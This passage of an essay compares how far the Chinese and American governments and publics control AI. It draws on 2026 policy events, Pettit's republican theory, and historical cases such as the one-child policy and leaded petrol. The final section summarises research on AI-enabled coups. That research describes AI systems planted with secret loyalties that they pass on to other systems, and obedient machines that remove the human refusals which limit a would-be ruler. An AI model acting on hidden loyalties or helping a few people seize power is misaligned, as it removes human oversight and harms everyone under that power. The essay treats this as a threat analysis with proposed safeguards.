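She concludes that Chinese AI is intellectually passive at the frontier, however impressive its products are, and that the dependence is growing.

If she is right, the Party controls what Chinese models may say and which chips they run on, while people in San Francisco decide what the best Chinese researchers try to build. That would seriously weaken the claim that China's leaders direct its technology. Statements by laboratory leaders offer some support for her second point. According to jacquesthibs, Zhipu wants its next model to train itself entirely, and Tencent's chief AI scientist calls self-improvement "a very plain idea".

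But the idea may be one that anyone would have. If two laboratories both want better models and software can help build them, each has a reason to work on that software without copying the other. Imitation is also a choice. Japanese carmakers began by studying American ones, and nobody now thinks American carmakers control Toyota. To show real dependence, Wang would need cases in which Chinese laboratories followed an American goal against their own interests or their government's.

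There is also evidence of influence in the other direction. 凤凰网 cites research by MIT and the model library Hugging Face, which found that Chinese models accounted for 17.1 per cent of downloads of open models in the past year and American models for 15.8 per cent. People can download and adapt these models, and Chinese companies did more than most to make it normal to release powerful models this way. Wang's argument is therefore stronger for frontier research than for how most people get AI.

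### A voluntary framework and a forced withdrawal

Donald Trump began his second term opposed to most limits on AI. ChinaFile traces his administration's change of mind to April 2026, when Anthropic announced that it could not yet release its Mythos model to the public because the model was so good at finding weaknesses in software. In June Trump signed an executive order that set up a "voluntary framework", under which companies give the government access to their most advanced models for up to 30 days before release. The order states that it does not create any licence requirement.

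That disclaimer might mean little in light of what officials did the same month. On 12 June the Commerce Department used export controls to make Anthropic withdraw its two most advanced models. Export controls normally restrict what Americans may send abroad, and the department could presumably use them here because a model that anyone can use online has foreign users. Anthropic could offer the models again from 1 July. At the government's request, OpenAI limited the first release of its GPT-5.6 model. A Lawfare article from October 2026 concluded that the United States now has a licensing system in practice.

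No judge had to approve the withdrawal, and it took effect as abruptly as the halt to Ant's share sale. A company that has seen this happen will probably treat the government's next "voluntary" request as an order. But Anthropic got its models back after 19 days, while Ant has never sold its shares to the public.

American companies can also resist their government. Early in 2026 the Department of War demanded unrestricted use of Anthropic's models, and when the company refused, the government labelled it a risk to military supply chains. Anthropic sued, and in March a federal judge in California temporarily blocked much of the punishment. An appeals court let a related measure stand while the case continued. No leading Chinese laboratory has openly refused a comparable demand from its government.

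### State laws, subpoenas and election money

Congress has passed no general law on AI safety, so states have written their own. Since January 2026, California has required the largest developers to publish how they deal with catastrophic risks and to report serious safety incidents within 15 days, or within 24 hours if people's lives are in immediate danger. The law also protects employees who report such dangers, and a violation can cost a company up to $1 million. New York's law takes effect in January 2027 and gives companies 72 hours to report an incident.

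Neither California nor New York can stop a company from releasing a model, partly because of opposition from AI companies. Both legislatures voted for more control over AI than their governors accepted. In 2024 California's legislature passed a bill that would have required developers to be able to shut their models down completely. Google, Meta and OpenAI opposed it, and Governor Newsom vetoed it. In June 2025 New York's legislature voted to forbid the release of any model that posed an unreasonable risk of critical harm, but Governor Hochul negotiated the removal of that ban before signing the bill.

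The president has tried to weaken the state laws as well. After the Senate voted 99 to 1 against a ban on them in July 2025, he ordered the Justice Department that December to sue states over their AI laws and threatened to withhold some of their federal funds. An executive order cannot repeal a state's law, so the companies still have to obey the state laws.

Companies spend heavily on these disputes. Meta alone spent about $26 million on federal lobbying in 2025. Leading the Future, a political fund whose backers include the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, raised $125 million that year to support candidates who favour light regulation. Its first target was Alex Bores, a congressional candidate who had sponsored New York's law. In February 2026 Anthropic gave $20 million to a rival group that wants stronger rules. The industry is therefore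 divided, but only those who could give millions of dollars had a say in which arguments the groups' advertisements would make.

Federal officials can also apply existing laws to AI. In October 2026 the Federal Trade Commission confirmed that it had demanded documents from Anthropic and OpenAI, and Axios reported later that month that the commission also wanted testimony from Anthropic's executives. CBS News reported that the documents concerned safety incidents, safeguards and privacy. The commission has no special authority over AI, but it can punish unfair or deceptive business practices. If a company publicly promises to test every model in a certain way and then skips the test, it may have deceived its customers. The inquiry could therefore make voluntary promises almost as binding as law, though it could also lead companies to promise less.

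The European Union chose a general law instead. Its AI Act, which dozens of parties and governments negotiated, took effect in August 2024. It bans a few uses, such as scoring people's social behaviour in ways that lead to unjustified treatment. Since August 2025, developers of general-purpose models have had to document them, and developers of the most powerful ones have also had to assess and reduce serious risks. The strictest rules cover high-risk uses such as hiring and credit, and were due in August 2026. In 2026 European lawmakers agreed to postpone most of them until December 2027, and those for AI built into products such as machinery until August 2028. The technical standards were late, and companies had complained about the cost.

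### Local votes on data centres

The clearest public decision about AI in either country came from American towns. On 3 November 2026, voters in ten states considered 41 local measures on data centres, by CNBC's count, and sided against the data centres in nearly all of them. The news organisation Capital B reported that the industry's only win was in Harwood, North Dakota. Opponents worried about electricity bills, water and air pollution.

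These votes meet several of the tests for human agency, because ordinary people prevailed over wealthy companies that wanted a different outcome. But voters decided only where the computers would not go. A company that loses in one county can try the next, and the ballots gave voters no say in what the AI should do. If enough places refuse, however, building will become slower and more expensive, and voters will have restrained the industry without any official having planned it.

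Chinese residents have no such ballots, but they sometimes get their way by protesting. In July 2013 the city of Heshan cancelled a uranium processing plant a day after hundreds of people marched against it. Protesters in China take a much greater personal risk than voters do, and they cannot count on officials to back down again.

### What Trump and Xi agreed

In 2026 the two governments also resumed talks about AI risks, after a single round in Geneva in 2024 that had made little progress. Trump sounded unenthusiastic during Xi's visit to Washington in September, saying that he wanted to leave AI "exactly where it is" and that China agreed (Political Wire, *Trump Says No Moves Toward U.S.-China AI Guardrails*, 2026). But officials had just held a dialogue on the subject (Roytburg, *The U.S. and China are quietly talking AI guardrails*, 2026). By the end of the visit the two countries had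 agreed on a channel for dealing with AI incidents (CBS News, *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel*) and on another meeting by November (Berkowitz, *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions*, 2026).

Trump and Xi met again in Shenzhen on 19 November. The next day Bessent announced that they had agreed that people should always be involved in military decisions that use AI, and that no major military operation should begin without a person taking part. Trump said they had also agreed to "do some joint guardrails", jacquesthibs reports.

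China's published account is more modest. Xinhua's *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-U.S. relations* (2026) contains one sentence on AI, in which Xi says the two countries should coordinate against its risks and keep it under human control. It does not mention an agreement. In Shenzhen, Trump still warned that regulation could hold back innovation, according to Euronews' *Trump rejects global AI regulation as Xi calls for safety cooperation* (2026). Ordoñez (2026), in *Trump touts meeting with Xi and Putin but offers few results*, found little of substance in what Trump told reporters afterwards.

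Even if both leaders meant what Bessent said, much depends on the words "involved" and "major". For example, an officer who spends ten seconds approving a target that a computer has chosen is involved. Udinmwen (2026) points out in *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* that neither side has explained how the agreement would work. Xi and President Joe Biden set a precedent in November 2024, when they agreed that people should control decisions to use nuclear weapons. That pledge was narrower, and it was harder for either country to deny because it appeared in both countries' accounts.

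The two governments kept competing despite the talks. Three days before the leaders met, the Commerce Department tightened its restrictions on advanced chips, including those that Chinese companies rent in data centres outside China. Bessent said the military agreement had nothing to do with competition. He may be right about the decision to launch an attack, since neither leader would want a machine to start a war. But a general who thinks the enemy's computers react faster will be under pressure to give his own officers less time to decide.

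### The five questions put to both governments

| Question | China | United States |
|---|---|---|
| Can the government stop or redirect AI? | It can keep a service from the public. No public case shows it halting a laboratory's training. | It made Anthropic withdraw two models. No public case shows it halting a laboratory's training. |
| Who prevails in a dispute? | Officials, on what models may say. The chip quality available limits them on hardware. | Federal officials in June, companies over state legislators on the strictest rules, voters over data centre developers. |
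| Does the result last? | Registration has lasted since 2023. The guidelines on agents are too new to judge. | The withdrawal lasted 19 days. Any president can revoke an executive order. |
| Could the government afford to choose otherwise? | It accepts slower progress in return for domestic chips, so it has some room. | It has a lead in computing power, so it has some room. |
| Who can remove or overrule it? | Nobody outside the Party leadership. | Judges, Congress and voters. |

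On the fourth question, each government has accepted a delay when it wanted something else enough, though each talks as if the race with the other leaves it no choice. China's leaders slowed their own laboratories for the sake of independence, and American officials took the country's best models off the market for almost three weeks. Neither government has shown that it would accept a longer delay for safety.

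Caixin reported on 4 November that the Democrats had won back both houses of Congress. They will be able to hold hearings on Trump's AI policy from January 2027, so the fifth answer for the United States may soon matter more. Trump can still veto any law they pass.

Secrecy makes it hard to judge how much control either government has, and the most important missing evidence about the June withdrawal is American. Outsiders cannot tell what changed between 12 June and 1 July. If Anthropic made its models safer, the government redirected a technology, but if officials relented because the company or its customers complained, the company prevailed. The Information reported in November that the administration would not release information about its testing framework, so voters cannot judge how officials are using it, and other companies cannot learn what will get a model withdrawn.

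In China the gaps in the public record begin earlier in the process. The Cyberspace Administration publishes the services it has registered, which numbered 346 by March 2025, but not those it rejected or the changes it demanded before registration. We cannot tell whether a telephone call from an official has ever led a laboratory to drop a dangerous project. We also cannot tell whether the planning commission, the internet regulator or Xi himself has delayed the AI law.

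## Whether control by a few counts as human agency

"People are in charge" can mean that some person decides, that an organised group decides, or that those who have to live with the result decide. If the Party's archives opened and showed that Xi had personally held up China's AI law, outsiders would know that a person had settled the matter, rather than competition or bureaucratic drift. They still could not say that the Chinese people control AI, because this would not show that the public had any part in the decision.

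### A ban on driverless taxis

If a ruler bans driverless taxis because he finds them undignified, although 80 per cent of residents want them, he has exercised agency, and a good deal of it if he resisted hard lobbying by the manufacturers. His government may not have exercised any. If ministers studied the question and he announced their conclusion, the government decided, but if they learned of the decision after he had made it, they only carried out his wishes. The residents decided nothing in either case. If he had shared their taste and allowed the taxis, they would have been happier but would have had no more say.

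The same taxis could disappear in other ways.

| How the taxis disappear | Did a person decide? | Did a group decide? | Did the people affected decide? |
|---|---|---|---|
| The ruler bans them on his own | Yes | No | No |
| A ruling committee debates the matter and bans them | Yes, its members | Yes | No |
| Residents change their minds and vote for a ban | Yes, the voters | Yes | Yes |
| Each firm drops them because human drivers are cheaper | Only about its own cars | No | Only by choosing which taxi to take |

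People who fear that nobody can stop a technology will prefer a ruler's ban to leaving the decision to the market, but those who fear living by other people's decisions have little reason to. Even voting is imperfect, because a taxi driver with a family to support has far more at stake than an occasional passenger but gets the same vote.

### What it takes for a group to decide

The philosophers Christian List and Philip Pettit have worked out when a group can act as an agent in its own right. In *Group Agency and Artificial Intelligence*, List says that any agent must represent how things are, have a goal for how they should be, and be able to act on its surroundings to pursue that goal. Acting together once does not make a group an agent. Pettit's *Five elements of group agency* (2023) gives the example of strangers on a beach who form a human chain to save a drowning child. They have no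 procedure for deciding what to do in a new situation, such as a child stuck on a cliff, but a company or a church does.

Majority voting alone may not give a group coherent views. Suppose three leaders must decide whether to restrain a payment app. They agree that they should do so only if the app is dangerous and they can restrain it without hurting growth.

| | Is it dangerous? | Can we restrain it without hurting growth? | Should we restrain it? |
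|---|---|---|---|
| **Leader A** | Yes | No | No |
| **Leader B** | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| **Leader C** | No | Yes | No |
| **Majority** | Yes | Yes | No |

Each leader is consistent, but by majority vote the group accepts both reasons for acting and still refuses to act. Pettit's remedy is for the members to check each vote against earlier ones and, if two votes clash, reopen one of them. The group may then adopt a view that most of its members voted against. List and Pettit's *Group agency and supervenience* (2005) states that a rational group's judgement on one question cannot generally depend only on what its members think about that question.

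Real governments often skip the check. The United States had a law banning TikTok and an administration promising not to enforce it. Xi asked whether every province needed an AI industry while the national leadership demanded faster progress in AI. Still, both states meet List's conditions most of the time, and so does Google. If the Party's decisions count as human agency because an organised group of people made them, then a corporation's decisions do too, and the contrast between a China run by people and a West run by markets becomes much weaker.

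A group can also be an agent when its members have little freedom. They must knowingly play their parts, but Pettit accepts that they may do so unwillingly, like workers who take a job because the alternative is starvation. Pettit also thinks that if everyone follows one man's instructions, the result may be an individual with many helpers rather than a group agent.

That possibility matters more in China than it used to. For about two decades the Politburo Standing Committee worked by consensus, which was meant to contain rivalry among its members. According to *Retrofitting Leninism* (Gallagher 2023), a review of a book on public participation in China, Xi has replaced this with a single authoritative leader, and officials have become less willing to criticise policies associated with him. It is hard to see from outside how far this has gone, but if Gallagher is right, the Party now makes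 fewer decisions as a group and more often carries out the decisions of one person.

### The kindly master

Pettit's *Republican Freedom in Choice, Person and Society* argues that freedom requires more than being left alone, which is how many people think of it. If freedom meant getting what you want, a prisoner could free himself by learning to like prison, so the philosopher Isaiah Berlin concluded that a free person needs every door open, including the ones he has no wish to use. Pettit adds a doorkeeper who can shut any door whenever he likes. Even if he never does, people get through only because he lets them. Pettit argues that their freedom shouldn't depend on his preferences any more than on their own, so there must also be no doorkeeper. He calls this freedom as non-domination.

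Roman writers made the same point about slaves with a kindly master. In a version in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Republicanism*, a slave learns to read his master's moods and suffers fewer beatings. His life has improved, but hardly anyone would say he is becoming free. A benevolent ruler stands in the same relation to a whole country. Jack Ma's position before 2020 was similar in this one respect, since he could do almost anything he liked until the regulators changed their minds.

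Some critics reply that non-domination is just an obscure name for being safe from interference. If the chance that a ruler will interfere is one in a thousand, they see little to complain about. Philosophers who share Pettit's view, who call themselves republicans, answer that the chance can fall either because the ruler is kinder or because he has less power, and only the second makes people less dependent on him.

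The philosopher Thomas Simpson raised a harder problem, which is that any person's neighbours could overpower him if enough of them agreed, so everyone seems to be dominated all the time. Pettit allows that domination comes in degrees and depends partly on how difficult or dangerous it would be to interfere. That seems right, since neighbours would have to organise first, while a ruler only has to give an order. It also means that no country can claim to have abolished domination.

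The United States certainly can't. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy notes that the Roman tradition had separate words for domination by the state and by private parties. One of Pettit's examples of a private master is an employer who can fire workers at will, as most American employers can. The Hangzhou court made a worker freer in this respect when it protected him after an AI upgrade.

Pettit proposes a "tough-luck test" for whether a state dominates its people. Every law disappoints somebody, and the state passes the test if the losers can reasonably blame bad luck rather than rulers who are hostile or indifferent to people like them. He thinks they can if everyone has an equal share of control over the government, through limits on officials' powers, ways of challenging them, and elections. The owners of Chinese tutoring firms had no such control when the Party closed their industry.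 Americans have these procedures, but a voter who thinks that donors wrote the law will not blame bad luck for the result.

Republicans disagree about whether elections are essential. Some hold that power stops being arbitrary once reliable, publicly known rules control it. On that view, the Party could make people considerably freer by binding its own officials to the law, even if it never held a competitive election. Others, including Pettit, think the people subject to power must control it themselves, which rules out any government they cannot replace.

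### Handing over the keys

Defenders of the Party can fairly reply that every modern society delegates. Americans do not vote on interest rates or on which drugs are safe, and Pettit would not want them to. He prefers to leave such decisions to appointed officials, because candidates for election would try to please particular supporters. Private power is often concentrated too. Mark Zuckerberg can outvote all of Meta's other shareholders, and Instagram users have no vote. *The Perfect Dictatorship?* (Bequelin 2026), a generally critical review of Lind's work on China, credits the Party with not letting private interests dictate legislation, as Bequelin thinks they do in America today.

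Pettit uses an example to distinguish delegation from domination. Andrea gives Bob the keys to her drinks cupboard and tells him not to return them without 24 hours' notice, however much she begs. Bob can refuse her tonight, but he is following her instructions, and she can have the keys back tomorrow. A central bank is in roughly Bob's position if legislators have set its goals and can change them. Chinese citizens have no comparable way to make the Party give up its power.

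The Party says the people gave their consent through the revolution and renew it through continual consultation. Xi calls the system "whole-process people's democracy" and contrasts it with countries where, he says, voters matter only at election time. Officials invited online comments on the five-year plan that began in 2026 and reported receiving more than three million. The number is evidence that people put in a good deal of effort, but not that any comment changed the plan.

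### Consultation without elections

The political scientist Dimitar Gueorguiev has looked for evidence that public input has an effect. In China Focus' *Controlled inclusion in participatory governance*, an interview about his book *Retrofitting Leninism*, he describes a system in which the Party invites opinions on an agenda it sets and limits how far participants can coordinate. People may choose between official options or report a corrupt mayor, but the Party never asks them who should lead.

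Gueorguiev first tested whether complaints about corruption lead to investigations. The two rise together, but that could be because people complain more after reading about a crackdown. Since better telephone and internet networks make complaining easier, he used those networks alone to estimate how many complaints each place would produce. Places with higher estimates still had more investigations. This method works only if good networks do not help investigators in other ways, which is debatable because prosecutors also use telephones. Even so, his result fits the experiment in which county officials replied more often to a man who threatened to complain to their superiors.

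He also compared nearly identical local policies and found that governments were much less likely to repeal or amend those they had opened to public comment. Consultation may have exposed mistakes early, but officials may also have consulted mostly where they expected agreement, in which case the policies would have lasted anyway.

Two national cases suggest that the public has some influence, but within limits. The government has held several rounds of consultation on a property tax and keeps postponing it. Gueorguiev thinks public opposition is the likely reason, although he admits that nobody outside knows, and officials own homes too. Before passing a labour contract law in 2007, the government let employers and workers argue in public. This gave both sides a hearing, but it also made the leadership's choice easier to justify, because the government could present its own version as a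 benevolent compromise.

Gardels (2022), in *China's Inclusive Authoritarianism*, thinks digital technology has made this kind of listening good enough to provide "systemic accountability" without elections. The state watches citizens, and citizens use the same networks to report on officials and companies. But a citizen who reports a corrupt mayor relies on the mayor's superiors to care. Thornton (2023), in *Retrofitting Leninism*, writes that Gueorguiev's study is positive partly because it mostly leaves out policy failures and popular discontent. Gueorguiev told China Focus that officials had made the new rules on gaming and education behind closed doors, and that one-man rule undermines consultation because any objection to a policy becomes an objection to the ruler.

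His evidence supports a modest version of the Party's claim. Chinese people do influence policy, probably more than many Westerners assume. That influence is valuable, but they have it only on matters where the leadership chooses to hear from them.

### Eighty-four per cent and thirty-eight per cent

If the Chinese public wants what the Party is doing anyway, its lack of control may seem unimportant. A survey of attitudes to AI provides some evidence that the public does want it. According to openDemocracy's *Understanding China's pragmatic AI optimism*, 84 per cent of Chinese respondents were excited about AI, against 38 per cent of Americans. Stanford published the comparison, but the polling company Ipsos collected the data, in March and April 2025. Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026) notes that Ipsos supplied the Chinese results separately and may not have published them itself.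 Ipsos interviews people online, and its Chinese respondents tend to be more urban and better educated than the population, so the true figure for China may be lower, though this is unlikely to account for the whole 46-point gap.

Respondents answer some questions more truthfully than others, and researchers can check this with a list experiment. They show a random half of the respondents three harmless statements and ask only how many they agree with. The other half see the same three plus a sensitive one, such as a statement supporting the Party. If the first group averages 1.8 and the second 2.4, about 60 per cent agree with the sensitive statement, although no individual has revealed an answer. In 2024, Erin Baggott Carter, Brett Carter and Stephen Schick published two such experiments conducted in China. More than 90 per cent of respondents supported the Party when asked directly, but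 only 50 to 70 per cent did so when the list hid their answers.

Few people would be as afraid to say they dislike chatbots, so most of the excitement about AI is probably sincere. A bigger problem is what people have been able to learn. Gallagher reports that Chinese respondents trusted the government less after Gueorguiev told them how extensive its social credit system was. The system uses records of people's and companies' conduct to reward or punish them. The respondents' earlier trust was sincere, but it depended partly on not knowing what the government was doing.

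People can also be sincerely enthusiastic about something they think they could not refuse, as Pettit's prisoner was when he learned to like his cell. openDemocracy traces the Chinese mood to memories of poverty and of the nineteenth century, when industrial powers defeated a China that had fallen behind, and to a belief that nobody can hold technology back.

Only 31 per cent of Americans trust their government to regulate AI responsibly, the lowest share in any country surveyed, according to Stanford HAI. Some 41 per cent expect federal regulation not to go far enough, while 27 per cent expect it to go too far. Companies are still building the technology very quickly. On this evidence, AI policy fits what the public says it wants better in China than in the United States. Americans have more means of changing the policy, but so far they have not used them to get the regulation many want.

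### One child

A government that usually gives people what they want can still make a terrible mistake, and then it matters who can stop it. China's one-child policy began with a forecast by Song Jian, a missile scientist and expert in control theory, the mathematics of steering a system towards a target. On a trip to Europe in 1978, he came across models that treated population as a system to be steered by controlling births. In *Just One Child* (2008), the anthropologist Susan Greenhalgh argues that his calculations persuaded China's leaders that they had to limit couples to one child.

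The arithmetic is easy to follow. Women need to have about 2.1 children each to keep a population steady, so at three children each, every generation is 3 ÷ 2.1 times as large as the one before. Over four generations, or roughly a century, the population grows by a factor of

(3 ÷ 2.1)⁴ ≈ 4.2

China had almost a billion people, and Song's team forecast more than four billion by 2080 if women went on having three children. The calculation was sound, but the assumption was poor because the birth rate was already falling fast. It had dropped from nearly six children per woman in 1970 to fewer than three by the end of the decade, under an earlier campaign for later marriage and smaller families. Some historians think Greenhalgh gives Song too much credit, because senior leaders such as Chen Yun were already calling for one child in 1979. Song's equations may have given scientific authority to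 a policy those leaders already wanted.

In September 1980 the Party announced the one-child policy in an open letter to its members. The letter suggested that a different policy might be possible in thirty years, but the one-child policy lasted thirty-five. Officials soon let many rural couples have a second child if the first was a girl, but enforcement could be brutal, and in 1983 alone doctors carried out more than 20 million sterilisations. Wang describes the Party's philosophy as giving the state as much discretion as possible and individuals as few rights as possible.

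The leadership had reasons to reconsider much earlier. From 1985 it let Yicheng county in Shanxi province try a two-child rule, and the county's population grew more slowly than the country's. By the early 1990s Chinese women were having too few children to keep the population steady. In 2004, and again in later years, a group of demographers asked the government to change the policy. But family-planning officials insisted that parents were hiding births and adjusted the fertility figures upwards. They also had hundreds of thousands of jobs to protect, and local governments had come to rely on the fines.

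China allowed couples to have two children from January 2016 and three from 2021, yet births fell by about half between 2016 and 2024. The earlier one-child policy may not be the main cause, because births have also fallen sharply in South Korea and Taiwan, which never imposed such a limit. This makes the policy's coercion harder to defend, since much of the decline would probably have happened without it.

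### Zero-Covid

Zero-Covid is a more difficult case, because at first it worked. The government locked down Wuhan in January 2020 and had largely stopped the virus by April. By the end of 2021 it had reported fewer than 5,000 deaths. At the American death rate, China would have lost about 3.5 million people. People need to be alive to exercise any other kind of agency, and for two years most Chinese people could also live more normally than Americans.

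The Omicron variant spread much faster, which changed the balance between the benefits and harms of China's zero-COVID policy. Shanghai confined most of its 25 million residents for about two months in the spring of 2022, and some struggled to get food. In May the head of the World Health Organization said the policy was not sustainable, and Chinese censors removed his remarks from social media. Xi defended the policy at the Party congress in October.

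On 24 November a fire killed ten people in a block of flats in Urumqi, a city under restrictions for more than three months. Many people believed that barriers had slowed residents' escape, which officials denied. Crowds protested in Shanghai, Beijing and other cities, some holding blank sheets of paper, and on 7 December the government dropped most of its controls. The protests may have hastened the decision, but Omicron was already spreading faster than officials could trace it, and cities were running out of money for testing.

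The government had made few preparations. Only about 40 per cent of people over 80 had received a booster vaccination. Officials reported around 83,000 deaths in hospital by early February 2023, while researchers in Seattle estimated 1.87 million excess deaths among people over 30 in December and January. Their estimate is uncertain because they had to extrapolate from obituaries at Chinese universities and from internet searches, but the official count left out everyone who died at home. Gallagher asks whether policymakers did not plan for an alternative because they were afraid of seeming to criticise Xi. A small leadership can reverse a policy within days, but the country will be unprepared if everyone is afraid to discuss the change beforehand.

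### Leaded petrol

Americans took far longer to correct a mistake of their own. In 1921 Thomas Midgley, an engineer at General Motors, discovered that adding a lead compound to petrol stopped engines from knocking. Companies began selling leaded petrol in 1923, and within two years several workers who made the additive had gone mad and died. At a public conference in 1925, the physiologist Yandell Henderson and the physician Alice Hamilton warned that lead from exhausts would slowly poison the public. A government committee found no good grounds for a ban but recommended further study, most of which the industry paid for over the next forty years.

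The geochemist Clair Patterson kept finding lead everywhere while trying to measure the age of the Earth, and in 1965 he challenged the industry's view. Congress passed a strong clean air law in 1970. An environmental group then sued the government for delaying, and in 1973 a court gave the government thirty days to decide about lead. The manufacturer of the additive also sued and narrowly lost. Regulators cut the amount of lead sharply in the 1980s, and the final ban on leaded petrol for cars took effect in 1996. A 2022 study estimated that more than half of the Americans alive in 2015 had been exposed to harmful levels of lead as young children.

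| Mistake | A prominent public warning | End of the policy or product | Time between them |
|---|---|---|---|
| One-child limit | 2004 | January 2016 | About 11 years |
| Zero-Covid under Omicron | May 2022 | December 2022 | 7 months |
| American leaded petrol | 1925 | January 1996 | About 70 years |

Three famous cases cannot show which system corrects itself faster, and the starting dates are debatable. Counting from the Yicheng experiment would add almost twenty years to the first row. But the table does count against the view that elections and courts guarantee quick corrections. Americans held twelve presidential elections between Henderson's warning and the court's order of 1973. Popper wanted voters to be able to dismiss a government, but they can do so only for a harm they know about, and a few companies controlled most of the knowledge about lead.

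China banned leaded petrol in 2000, only four years after the United States, drawing on evidence from scientists abroad. Patterson lost oil industry funding over his work on lead, but he could keep publishing, and campaigners could use his results to sue their government. The Chinese demographers could appeal to the leadership, but then had to wait for it to agree.

### Power without helpers

So far every ruler in this comparison has needed other people. Xi's officials can delay carrying out his orders, and an American president needs officers, civil servants and companies to carry out his. Tom Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Rose Hadshar argue in *AI-Enabled Coups* (2025) that AI could remove this limit if it can do the work of soldiers, administrators and weapons researchers better than people can. In their scenario somebody seizes control on purpose, whereas gradual disempowerment could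 happen without anyone intending it.

A rough calculation shows why helpers matter. Suppose a coup needs the cooperation of n people, and each has a chance r of refusing and thereby stopping it. If they decide independently, the coup succeeds with probability

(1 − r)ⁿ

If a plan needs all 20 commanders to comply, and each has a 10 per cent chance of refusing, it succeeds about 12 per cent of the time. If machines that always obey replace all but three of the commanders, the chance of success rises to 73 per cent. Real officers watch one another, so their decisions are not independent, but the plan is still more likely to succeed when fewer people can refuse.

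Davidson and colleagues identify three ways this could happen. A head of state could insist on military and government AI that obeys him personally instead of the law. Someone who helps build the systems could give them a secret loyalty, which those systems might pass on to others they help design. Or a few people at a leading company could keep the best models for themselves and use them to plan, persuade and develop weapons while everyone else had only weaker ones.

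The danger exists in both countries but takes different forms. An American president or company head would have to get round courts, elections and rival firms. A Chinese leader faces fewer such obstacles, and AI might free him mainly from the Party, whose members still have to enforce his orders and could in principle unite to remove him. In Pettit's terms, what remains of a group agent could then give way to a single person acting through AI.

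Davidson and colleagues recommend that governments buy AI from several suppliers, let independent experts inspect it for hidden loyalties, and make sure that military systems refuse illegal orders and never answer to just one person. These measures seem sensible, but each depends on someone having the power to enforce it. Having several suppliers makes it harder for one company to plant a hidden loyalty in every system, but it also lets a government replace a company that refuses its demands, as Anthropic did this year. A rule that machines must obey the law protects people only as well as the law does, and China's constitution puts the Party's leadership beyond legal challenge.

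The argument is a forecast about machines that can replace people almost completely, and nobody has yet carried out a coup with AI. But it does expose a gap in the promises both governments now make. According to Bessent, Trump and Xi have agreed that a person should take part in any major military operation, and a leader who commanded an army of machines by himself would be keeping that promise.
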